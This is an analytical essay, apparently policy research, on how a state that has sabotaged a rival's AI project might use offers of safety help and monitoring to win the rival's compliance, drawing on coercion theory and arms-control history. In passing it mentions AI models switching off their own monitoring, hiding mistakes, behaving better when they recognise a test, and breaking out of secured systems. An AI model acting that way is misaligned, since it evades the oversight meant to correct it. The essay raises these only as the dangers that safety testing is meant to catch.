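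*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) offers two other reasons why strong coercers fail. In its bargaining model, a state that gives way gains a reputation for doing so, which invites more demands. A coercer can make up for this with a smaller demand or a side payment, but strong states tend to underestimate how much a weaker state fears for its reputation, so they offer too little.

The second reason is the size of the demand. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser treats coercion as an ultimatum. The coercer demands part of something the target owns, and the target either accepts or fights a war that gives the winner everything but harms both sides. The coercer doesn't know how willing the target is to fight. A larger demand brings a larger gain if the target accepts but is more likely to start a war, and a more powerful coercer is more willing to take that risk.

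An example with made-up numbers shows one way this can happen. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the coercer has a 60% chance of winning a war, and the target's losses from fighting, whoever wins, are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. If the coercer's own losses from fighting would be 0.2, its best demand is 0.7 of the prize, and the target refuses 25% of the time. If they would be only 0.05, its best demand rises to about 0.78, and the target refuses 44% of the time. A coercer loses much less through sabotage than through war, so a state that relies on sabotage has less reason to keep its demands modest.

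Sechser disagrees with Cebul and colleagues about why targets resist. If Sechser is right and B is worried about its reputation, safety help can serve as the side payment, and a generous enough offer might win B over. Cebul and colleagues think a target usually resists because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does. In that case, more help would achieve little until B's fear of further attacks had eased. In later statistical work, Sechser found that targets resist more often when the coercer is nearby, has attacked them before or can project power easily. Both explanations fit that finding, and he acknowledged that the data couldn't settle the question.

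Concern for reputation can also give a state reason to concede. Treisman (2004) points out that fighting uses up resources, so a state with several potential enemies may deter the others better if it concedes to one. B might accept A's terms to save its chips and engineers for a rival it fears more.

### The commitment problem

Complying may also leave B weaker when A makes its next demand. This is a form of the *commitment problem*, which political scientists associate with James Fearon's work in the 1990s. As Cebul and colleagues summarise it, the problem arises when a deal would shift the balance of power so much that nobody could enforce it afterwards. Even if A's government sincerely intends to ask for nothing more, it can't bind a future government, which could get more by asking again once B is weaker. B foresees this and refuses. Better information about A's present intentions wouldn't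 help, because B is worried about what A will want later.

Sechser's main historical example of the danger is the Winter War. In 1939, Stalin feared that Germany would attack Leningrad through Finland, so he demanded a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, islands in the Gulf of Finland, and a new border on the isthmus near Leningrad. His fear was reasonable, but the same concessions would presumably have made Finland harder to defend against the Soviet Union. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers, and Finland ceded more than Stalin had first asked for.

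B faces a similar choice if A keeps working on its own AI. A demand that B halt altogether would widen the gap between them every month. A demand for thorough testing would set B back less. In the rebuild example, the delay is four months, or two if A's research halves the safety work. Unlike a cash payment, the help therefore reduces the ground B loses by complying, but B still ends up two months behind where it would have been.

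### How much an offer reveals

B can't observe A's intentions, so it has to infer them from what A does. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is sincere, meaning that A would leave a compliant B alone. A then offers to share safety research. If 90% of sincere states would make this offer and 80% of insincere ones would too, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is sincere as

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

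The offer has hardly changed B's mind. If A instead stops its attacks, which 80% of sincere states but only 20% of insincere ones would do, the probability rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.

The table adds some other cases, assuming that the decision to make an offer and the decision to stop attacking are independent for each type of state.

| What B sees | Sincere states that would do this | Insincere states that would do this | B's belief that A is sincere |
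|---|---|---|---|
| A makes an offer | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| A makes no offer | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| A stops its attacks | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| A continues its attacks | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| A makes an offer and continues its attacks | 18% | 64% | 11% |
| A makes an offer and stops its attacks | 72% | 16% | 66% |

An action builds trust to the extent that a sincere state is more likely to take it than an insincere one. A sincere state is only 1.125 times as likely as an insincere one to make the offer, but 4 times as likely to halt its attacks. When both happen, nearly all the gain in trust comes from the halt. If the offer comes while the attacks continue, B ends up far more suspicious than it was at the start.

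The halt says more because it is a *costly signal*, an action that a state with bad intentions would find too expensive to imitate. Sharing a few testing methods costs an insincere A almost nothing and may make it look reasonable, so it has every reason to do so. If it stops its attacks, it gives up the delay they would have caused. Say each month of sabotage is worth *d* to an insincere A, and B's trust is worth *g*. A will fake a halt of *m* months only if

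*g* > *md*.

A halt of a few days is easy to fake, but having to halt for a year would deter most impostors. A sincere A also gives something up by halting, but less than an impostor does, because it wants B to test its models and is content to let a careful project continue.

However, a halt wouldn't prove that A is sincere, because an insincere A might stop after running out of targets, or to get B to relax and put all its new chips in one building. If half of insincere states would stop for such reasons, a halt would raise B's belief that A is sincere to only 41%.

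Public promises can also be costly signals. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus model when states use threats and when they use assurances. They find that threats are widely useful because they can secure a better deal, whereas assurances are needed only when there would otherwise be war. Cebul and colleagues explain that leaders in this model suffer politically at home if they break a public assurance. This penalty makes the assurance credible, but some scholars doubt that it is large enough in practice.

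B's doubt also changes how much help A has to offer. The earlier condition for compliance was *S* > (1 − *p*)(*V* − *C*), where *S* is the value of the help, *p* the chance that sabotage succeeds, *V* the value of the finished project and *C* what B has left if it complies. Let *q* be B's belief that A will keep its word, and *K* the extra loss to B if it complies and A attacks anyway. If B receives the help only when A keeps its word, compliance pays when

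*qS* > (1 − *p*)(*V* − *C*) + (1 − *q*)*K*.

Even if *K* is zero, a B that sees a 63% chance that A is sincere needs about 1.6 times as much help as it would if it trusted A completely. At 33% it needs about three times as much, and at 11% more than nine times. The more compliance weakens B, the larger *K* becomes and the more help B needs to compensate.

### When the attacks are secret

So far we have assumed that B can see that the attacks have stopped. But if A has never admitted to the attacks, it can't announce an end to them without admitting to them. A could promise B privately that it will stop, but its leaders wouldn't face political consequences at home for breaking a promise their public never heard. B would still have to check, and it can only observe whether its equipment keeps working.

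Suppose an insincere A would keep attacking at the earlier rate of 5% a month, while a sincere A would stop completely. B's project also has a 10% chance each month of an ordinary failure that looks just like sabotage. B again starts out 30% confident that A is sincere. After six months without a failure, its confidence has risen only to 37%, because six months without a failure were quite likely even if A had never stopped attacking.

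If there is one failure in those six months, B's belief falls to 28%, below where it started. Even if A keeps its promise, there is a 47% chance of at least one ordinary failure in that time, so a six-month secret pause has almost an even chance of leaving B more suspicious than before. Attacks by third parties add to this risk because B may blame A for them.

Unless A gives B a way to confirm that the attacks have stopped, A may not get credit for its restraint, and B can't tell whether its own restraint is having any effect.

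The nearest evidence from cyberspace comes from criminals, not from states sabotaging AI projects. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry virus to lock the files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries, and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. Pauly reports that a week later only about 300 victims had paid, just over 0.1%. One victim in Shanghai said that paying might not unlock the files, and the hackers did little to restore them. Some victims presumably had backups or couldn't work out how to pay, so doubts about the hackers' promise don't explain the whole figure. But the hackers earned very little even though they had already shown that they could do harm.

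### The case for pressure during talks

There is a serious argument against stopping the attacks as soon as talks begin, even though the points above seem to favour it. Sechser sees violence and negotiation as parts of a single bargaining process. If A stops whenever B agrees to talk, B can use the talks to buy time. In the rebuild example, where attacks have a 5% chance of succeeding each month, a hurried eight-month rebuild has a 66% chance of surviving. If A halts for six of those months, the chance rises to 90%. The halt is a believable signal because A gives up this much by making it, and A may be unwilling to make it for the same reason.

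Schelling also thought that compellence often requires a state to keep up the punishment until the other side acts. He gives the example of June 1945, when French forces had occupied part of northern Italy and refused to leave. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. The French knew who was applying the pressure and what would end it, and they could easily see whether the supplies had resumed, whereas the target of secret sabotage has none of this information.

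The survey by Cebul and colleagues also gives the argument some support. Chinese superiority made China's promise less believable, but it strengthened the threat by more, so respondents were less willing to resist overall.

Nuclear history suggests that pressure can start negotiations. According to Pauly, the invasion of Iraq helped persuade Qaddafi to explore a deal. In the same year, Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work under severe military threats, although nobody had tried to reassure it. This is the clearest exception to Pauly's argument, and he takes it to mean that a target will accept a weaker assurance when the threatened punishment is worse. But Iran's concession was only partial, because some of the programme went underground and into work that Iran could more easily deny. Its leaders then began to look for assurances. An AI project that responded this way would be harder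 for A to monitor and probably less safe.

American pressure on Japan in 1941 shows how negotiations under coercion can fail. The United States restricted oil exports to Japan, which got about 80% of its supply from America, and this made Japan more willing to compromise. On 28 August its ambassador offered significant concessions. Roosevelt responded on 3 September with two more conditions. Negotiations broke down, resumed in November, and ended after the United States made ten further demands on 26 November. Pauly argues that Japan's leaders had by then concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. He accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains the decision of a fanatical and militaristic government to go to war. Still, Roosevelt's response gave Japan little reason to think that more concessions would end the embargo.

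## Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Suppose A has stopped its attacks and B is willing to hear the offer. The safety help A offers has to be valuable enough that B is better off complying, and A has to give it without strengthening a project it was recently trying to disable. These requirements conflict because much of the knowledge that makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful.

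A also has to pick a danger that both governments want to reduce. Mitre's testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), lists five: decisive new weapons, shifts in national power, amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), which introduces a study of American and Chinese incentives, says that AGI could make conflict between the two mutually suspicious rivals more likely but could also give them reasons to cooperate. Those reasons are presumably strongest for weapons built by amateurs and for AI that escapes control, since a disaster of either kind in B could also hurt A. Neither government has much reason to help the other with new weapons.

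### Four risks of sharing

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible areas of cooperation by four risks. Joint safety work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, or help the rival in particular catch up. It could also expose national secrets, for example if a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks had to describe a country's own digital infrastructure. Finally, it could let a malicious partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

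They rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification means using technical methods to check claims about an AI system or a data centre. Protocols are written standards and best practices. Infrastructure is the computers and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safe it is.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
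|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but the researchers don't rule out cooperation in any of the four areas. They base these conclusions on reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and leave the benefits of cooperation to future work.

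It also considers rivals in general, whereas A has just wrecked B's data centre, so B would worry most about the last column. B can read a document from A with little danger, but software from A has to run on B's machines, and visiting engineers would learn where those machines are. Shared infrastructure and joint testing are probably much riskier for B than their ratings indicate.

Protocols get the best ratings because they record what both sides already know, but for the same reason B would learn very little from them. They could still make A's demand more specific by stating which tests B must finish before it trains a stronger model and which results would require it to stop. The two sides could start from the safety frameworks that several Western developers have published and the voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in 2024. B would have to watch for standards that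 favor A's companies, because states often use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, searched more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries for common ground and set aside topics that were too sensitive. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* advises the two governments to begin with one or two manageable areas. This is sensible advice for starting a dialogue, but a rival rebuilding its AI project in a hurry may need help with something more sensitive.

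### Incident reports

An incident report describes what went wrong, how the developers noticed and what they did about it. If one of A's models has learned to switch off its own monitoring, a one-page report could prompt B to look for the same behaviour in its own models. Reading it would take B almost no time, so it is a good offer to make to a state in a hurry.

In *Topics for track IIs*, a study of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two kinds of leak: *proliferation*, which spreads knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, and *unintended capabilities disclosure*, which reveals what a country's systems can already do. An incident report can disclose a lot about capabilities without causing much proliferation. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, for example, it also showed rival governments what its models could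 do.

Sending reports is riskier for B than receiving them, because an honest account of an accident would show A how far B's rebuild had progressed. A could start by sending its own reports and asking for none in return. B could still offer something less revealing, such as its experience of running a reporting system. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary, notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, and that American officials could learn from that experience. Before exchanging reports, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and who can see the details.

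### Research results

Research results could do more to shorten B's safety work, but they are also more likely to improve its models. RAND describes several ways this can happen. Some techniques serve both purposes directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can make it follow whatever values its developer prefers. Other results can be adapted, as when a developer uses a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Basic research can also help unintentionally. Researchers study the inner workings of models mainly to check that they are safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially useful to a developer with few chips, as B would be after losing a data centre.

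One reply is that B's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND partly accepts this, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The reply is more convincing for results already close to publication.

A could also share findings about which methods to avoid. Suppose A has found that a particular way of rewarding models teaches them to hide mistakes. B can avoid that method without learning how A trains its best models. B could still spend the time this saves on making its model more capable.

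### Security practice

Security advice is the help A has most reason to withhold, because A's threat depends on being able to reach B's project, though a state that has just lost a data centre would probably welcome it. As before, B complies only if the help is worth more than what B gives up by complying, multiplied by the chance that sabotage fails. If B gives up 100 and sabotage succeeds 60% of the time, the help has to be worth more than 40. If security advice lowers the success rate to 50%, the help has to be worth more than 50. B also keeps the advice if it later breaks the deal.

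A would give up less by sharing some security measures. Methods that stop a model from copying itself out of a data centre, or stop criminals from stealing it, protect A as well as B and do less to prevent sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a finished model, while each keeps its actual defences secret. Countries have already done something similar with cryptographic standards through the International Organization for Standardization. An open process like this would also help ease B's suspicion that a standard recommended by its attacker contains a weakness only A knows about.

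### Verification tools

Verification tools would help B prove that it is being careful, though they wouldn't make its model safer. Such proof matters if A is to attack cautious projects less often than reckless ones. A tool might confirm how much computing power a training run used, whether a developer trained a model on particular data, or whether reported audit results are genuine.

Jointly building verification tools could expose details of each side's chips, and a dishonest partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Two teams could do much of this work on harmless models in a third country, which would reveal far less than using a finished tool inside B's data centre.

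The tools may also come too late. Methods for proving mathematically that software meets a specification are decades old but remain badly underdeveloped for language models. Secure ways of checking how much computing power a developer has used are at an early stage. B would gain little from a joint research programme if the results arrived after it had finished rebuilding.

### A testing method without the tests

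A could offer its evaluation methods without handing over the tests. Suppose A has a good way of testing whether a model can break out of a secured computer system. The complete evaluation includes tasks, techniques for getting the model's best performance on them (known as *elicitation*), scoring rules, software, and the scores of A's own models. A gives B only a written method that explains what kinds of task to include, how many to write, how to score them and what result should stop the project. B then writes its own tasks, runs them on its own machines and keeps the results.

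A has good reasons to keep its test tasks private. If B trained its model on them, the model might get better at breaking out, and the test could become useless because a model can score differently on tasks it has already seen. Withholding access to A's models keeps B from studying or tampering with them.

The written method still saves B some work. Suppose B would need five weeks to work out the method for a good test and three more to write the tasks. With A's help, it needs only the three. If the earlier rebuild example otherwise stays the same, twelve months of careful work become a little under eleven, and the chance of surviving attacks at 5% a month rises from 54% to about 57%. The gain is small, though B might want a method for each of several dangers.

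A good method also stops B from relying on a test that is too short. If a model fails every one of *n* tasks, and the tasks are a fair and independent sample of the kind of task that matters, B can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below roughly

3/*n*.

Twenty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a success rate of almost 15%. Sixty lower the limit to about 5%, and it takes 300 to reach 1%. B's statisticians surely know this, but a hurried manager might settle for 20 tasks unless the agreed method called for 60.

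Elicitation, or bringing out a model's best performance, is the hardest part to share. Suppose B's model completes 5% of the tasks when B simply asks it to, and 30% when experts draw out its full ability. If B is supposed to stop at 10%, a simple test would pass a model that can reach three times the limit. But techniques that reveal a model's abilities can also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their systems. If A withholds its best techniques, the test it shares will be much less reliable.

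A could get around this by specifying how much effort to spend instead of which techniques to use. The method might require a separate team at B to spend two weeks trying to raise the model's score, with extra training allowed. Only the highest result would count. B would find its own techniques, so A wouldn't have to reveal any. But this would use up two of the five weeks B had saved.

B also needs to know whether its tasks are any good, which A can't judge without seeing them. Both states could test the same publicly available model. If it completes 40% of A's tasks and only 10% of B's, then either B's tasks are harder or its elicitation is weaker. In both cases, a low score for B's own model is less reassuring. To find out which explanation is right, both could run the public model on a set of harmless published tasks. If A gets 70% and B gets 45%, B's elicitation is probably weaker. A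 would have disclosed two scores for a public model and the fact that it is better at elicitation than B.

If the written method includes a check for a behaviour that nobody has described in public, B will suspect that one of A's models has shown it. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that a way of measuring a dangerous capability gives a developer who wants that capability something to aim for. B could write its own test for this purpose, but A's method would improve the measurement.

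Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, sees common standards for assessing AI as a promising area for the two countries, but he expects neither to give up uses of AI with military or intelligence value, such as finding unknown software flaws or persuading people to become spies. A government may therefore welcome the discovery that its model is very good at these things. Both sides have more to gain from tests of whether a model ignores instructions or conceals what it can do, since no government wants a model that does either. Tests of whether a model can break out of a secured computer fall somewhere in between, because the same skill would help it attack someone else's network.

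*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese developers know about testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations increasingly resemble American and British ones. This suggests that China needs reasons to use the basic method more than it needs the method itself. If so, an American offer would reveal little and be worth little to China unless it went beyond what is already public.

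Alternatively, A could run its tasks on B's model inside a sealed computing environment that hides the tasks from B and the model from A, and reports only the score. Early prototypes suggest such environments can keep test data private. Between friendly institutes, this could work better than sharing a written method, since B's model would take the real test. After an attack, B would probably refuse, because it would have to connect its model to a system containing material from A that it isn't allowed to inspect.

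### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes the most ambitious offer, merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, to create the best AI laboratory in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would split *inference compute*, the computing power for running finished models, roughly equally.

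Goldstein and Salib start from a difference between AI and nuclear weapons. They think AI disarmament has no chance because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses its medical, scientific and economic benefits, while one that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else. A model is also software, which its owner can copy for a rival at almost no cost. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. A promise to share wouldn't be enough, since either side could keep a better model secret and hand over a worse one. They argue that a joint laboratory solves this as long as it stays ahead of everyone else.

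Such a laboratory would make most of Bucknall and colleagues' worries irrelevant, because A and B would intend to share the information that might otherwise leak. It would also do more than any other offer to address B's reason for hurrying, since B would no longer be racing A for first place. A would have little reason to attack a laboratory full of its own researchers.

However, the proposal depends on trust that A and B don't have. Either government could hold back its best people and chips for a secret project, and the other would need a way to detect this before it could be sure that the joint laboratory was the best. The offer also makes no sense for some attackers. If A sabotaged B because it feared what B's government would do with a superintelligent system, it is unlikely to want to help build one and give B a copy. A might agree if it mainly feared coming second or B losing control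 of the system.

The merger would also take time. ITER, an international fusion project that pools the money and expertise of rival powers, is nine years behind schedule. Goldstein and Salib might welcome some delay, since they want developers to take more care, but B could hardly stop rebuilding and wait for a laboratory that might never open.

A shared computing centre for safety research would be a smaller step. It could help a state that had lost its chips, because testing and monitoring need a lot of computing power. But B would have to send its model to the centre, and a government could misuse the centre's machines to build something dangerous.

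### The precedent of nuclear locks

A *permissive action link* is a lock on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. The soldiers guarding the weapon don't normally have the code, so a thief or a rebellious officer who seizes the weapon can't simply use it. One country's locks also make its enemies safer, since they too would suffer from an unauthorised launch.

In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for coded locks on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An engineer who is told that a weapon should have a coded lock, and roughly how one works, can design one for a completely different weapon.

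Detailed designs are harder to share. The more closely a lock is built into a warhead, the more an explanation of the lock reveals about the warhead. The recipient would also have to reveal something about its own weapons to get help fitting the lock to them. And if it accepted a finished lock from a rival, it would have to wonder whether the rival had kept a way to disable the weapon.

Bucknall and colleagues take this case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) studies when states share nuclear safety and security technology. Ding argues that the complexity of the technology matters as well as the politics. A state can pass on a simple idea to an enemy it hardly knows. Transferring a complex system requires specialists from both sides to share practical know-how by working closely together, and they need some trust in one another to do this without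 giving away secrets.

The United States later considered helping China and Pakistan, with less success. RAND says that circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but that a lack of earlier contact hindered it. American officials also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it might keep them at higher readiness, which could raise the overall risk. The same kind of risk compensation can make AI safety research backfire.

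RAND also credits earlier contact between experts for the success with the Soviet Union, whereas Ding finds that sharing the simple early locks didn't require it. This disagreement matters because B's researchers have no reason to trust A's and may never have met them. If Ding is right, A could offer simple advice immediately, but detailed technical help would have to wait. RAND's view implies that even simple advice might fail unless the two sides' experts already knew each other.

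Contact alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that American and Chinese scientists began cooperating after the political opening of the early 1970s, and soon worked together on nuclear science, power and civil safety. China was eager to learn, and the United States was keen to resume the contacts that had ended in 1949. So the two countries had some nuclear relationship before the question of locks arose, though not the kind that sharing weapons technology required.

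Such relationships can also fade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, reports (NTI, 2026) that the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026. Brookings' *From Geneva AI Security and US-China Dialogue* (2026) attributes the survival of a similar unofficial dialogue on AI to shared interests rather than trust. That fits Ding's argument fairly well, since people can discuss dangers without trusting each other enough to hand over complex technology.

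The nuclear precedent has a serious limit, because the United States was not attacking the Soviet arsenal when it explained the locks. The Soviet government could take the advice as a sign that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. B would be getting advice from A just after A had wrecked its data centre, and could reasonably suspect that A wanted to slow it down or learn where it was rebuilding.

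The United States shared the locks because locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer, not to bargain over whether the Soviet Union could keep those weapons. The case supports giving safety knowledge to an enemy, but it is weak evidence that doing so can persuade the enemy to accept a demand. AI safety techniques also often make a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

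The precedent is most helpful for advice that B can check on its own. If A says that a certain way of rewarding models teaches them to hide mistakes, B can train a small model that way and see whether it happens. B doesn't have to run A's software, tell A anything, or trust A. If the warning proves correct, B can fix the problem while it is still rebuilding, and it has a reason to read A's next warning.

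## Monitoring that reassures and monitoring that exposes targets

B can check a warning about a training method on its own, but most of the package depends on what each side does out of the other's sight. A offers to attack careful rebuilds less often than careless ones, so it has to know which kind B is running. B, which gives up speed in return, has to be able to check that A is keeping its word.

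B's problem has few technical solutions. Sabotage leaves B nothing to photograph or count, and A is unlikely to let B's inspectors into its intelligence agencies. B can only study its own breakdowns, some of which good engineers can trace to innocent causes. But in the earlier example of a secret pause, even if B could explain every breakdown, a year without sabotage would raise its confidence in A only from 30% to about 44%, and by then a careful rebuild would be finished. Proposals for monitoring AI mostly address A's problem instead.

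### What A can see from outside

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), A has to check four things: that B did the training and testing it reports, that this work meets the agreed rules, that B's known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that B has no hidden data centres.

Without B's cooperation, A probably has the best chance of detecting hidden data centres. Satellite and infrared images, suppliers' statements and news reports can all help to find them. B could still build underground or spread its training over many small sites, so Baker and colleagues treat images only as a supplement. They also warn that finding a data centre is far from enough to know what it does. Power measurements may distinguish training a model from running one, but they don't show which model it is or whether anyone has tested it.

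Safety work is harder to see. Many tests consist of running the model, which looks much like any other use. If B stops training for a month after a bad result, A might attribute the pause to a shortage of chips. A can test the models B releases, but B might recognise the test and respond with its best behaviour. B may also never release the model A fears most.

A foreign intelligence service may learn more from the people on an AI project than from its buildings. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini names 1,254. Some of them presumably knew how long testing took, and the service might persuade one to talk. There will be fewer such people if AI takes over more of the engineering.

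### How many mistakes the package can survive

With evidence like this, A will sometimes attack the wrong kind of project. In the earlier hazard example, a cautious rebuild took 12 months and faced a 1% monthly risk of a crippling attack, while a careless one took 8 months and faced 5%. Now let A mistake each type for the other in a share *e* of cases. The monthly risks, in percentage points, become

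cautious: 1 × (1 − *e*) + 5 × *e* = 1 + 4*e*

careless: 5 × (1 − *e*) + 1 × *e* = 5 − 4*e*.

To a close approximation, caution is the safer choice for B if its monthly risk times its length is lower:

12 × (1 + 4*e*) < 8 × (5 − 4*e*)

12 + 48*e* < 40 − 32*e*

*e* < 28/80 = 35%.

| A's error rate | Monthly risk, cautious | Monthly risk, careless | Cautious rebuild survives | Careless rebuild survives |
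|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 89% | 66% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 84% | 69% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 80% | 71% |
| 35% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 69% | 78% |

At a 50% error rate, A's judgments are no better than chance, so its pressure no longer depends on B's conduct. The table assumes that A makes a new judgment every month. If A judges only once, the threshold is about 37%. The threshold also rises, to about 42%, if shared research shortens the cautious rebuild to 10 months, and B would tolerate still more errors if it feared accidents.

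The two kinds of mistake do unequal damage. If A wrongly accuses a share *a* of cautious projects and wrongly spares a share *m* of careless ones, caution pays when

12*a* + 8*m* < 7.

A false accusation weakens B's incentive 1.5 times as much as a missed violation does, because the cautious project stays exposed 1.5 times as long. A government that worries about looking naive will tend to err toward false accusations.

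But A can't ignore missed violations either, because a careless developer will imitate whatever signs of caution A looks for. Publishing a safety policy, for example, takes little effort. If A mistakes more than about 88% of careless projects for cautious ones, B has no reason to be careful, even if A never wrongly accuses a cautious project.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

A could reduce its errors by sending inspectors, but states often refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because the access that lets a rival check for cheating would also help it in a fight. They add that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain the lack of arms control, because a state could let its rival inspect whatever it wanted.

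In their model, A monitors and B may secretly arm. Let *λ* be the chance that B's secret effort succeeds in a given period, *τ* the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and *k* what the effort costs. *S* is the value that the deal creates compared with a breakdown, and *G* is what B gains from success compared with punishment. Leaving aside a discount for delayed payoffs, A can make it worth B's while to keep the deal if

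[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

To deter B from cheating, the chance that cheating comes to light, multiplied by the most A can take away, must be at least as large as what B expects to gain by trying. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises with the speed at which B could cheat, so fast AI progress would call for closer monitoring.

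The security requirement sets a maximum on how much monitoring can reveal. Above it, A does better by attacking with what it has learned than by keeping the deal, and B knows this. A deal is possible only if the minimum lies below this maximum. If access gave A no military advantage, some deal would always work, even with imperfect monitoring and however tempted B was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman leave false accusations out of their main model but note that these make a deal harder to sustain, since a state may then be punished even if it complies.

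B should accept only so much exposure in the rebuild example too. Suppose inspections cut A's error rate to 10%, so that a cautious B faces a 1.4% monthly risk, but what the inspectors learn makes A's attacks more likely to succeed. If B refuses inspections, A treats it as careless and attacks at the full 5% monthly rate. A cautious rebuild beats a hurried one only while its monthly risk stays below about 3.4%, so B should refuse inspections if they would make A's attacks more than about 2.4 times as likely to succeed.

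The historical cases fit the argument fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could hardly miss it. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where a country could quickly turn civilian factories and reservists to military use. Britain refused the inspections that France wanted, partly because British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and only secrecy protected the country. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard".

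The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a better monitoring method can reduce the danger of exposing too much. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled for narrower access, such as a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

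Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how many failed negotiations the trade-off explains. They also chose their cases for variety, so a sceptic could look for others where domestic politics mattered more.

AI projects are particularly hard to monitor. A large data centre is easy to spot, but its chips can do civilian, military or prohibited work, and they sit alongside the developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspections would expose fewer secrets.

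Disclosing a data centre's location is also dangerous. Baker and colleagues mention that a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But each of them could retaliate for an attack on those bases, and neither was sabotaging the other's arsenal at the time, whereas B has just lost a data centre to the state asking for the list.

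Some of this exposure is useful to A. Barnett and Scher think a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if states can see a good deal of each other's AI projects. B's security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous models, yet weak enough to let rival governments such as A watch and sabotage the project.

### What inspectors did in Iraq

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, almost always at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces, where he lived, were big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the programmes also guarded him. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request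 would endanger the regime.

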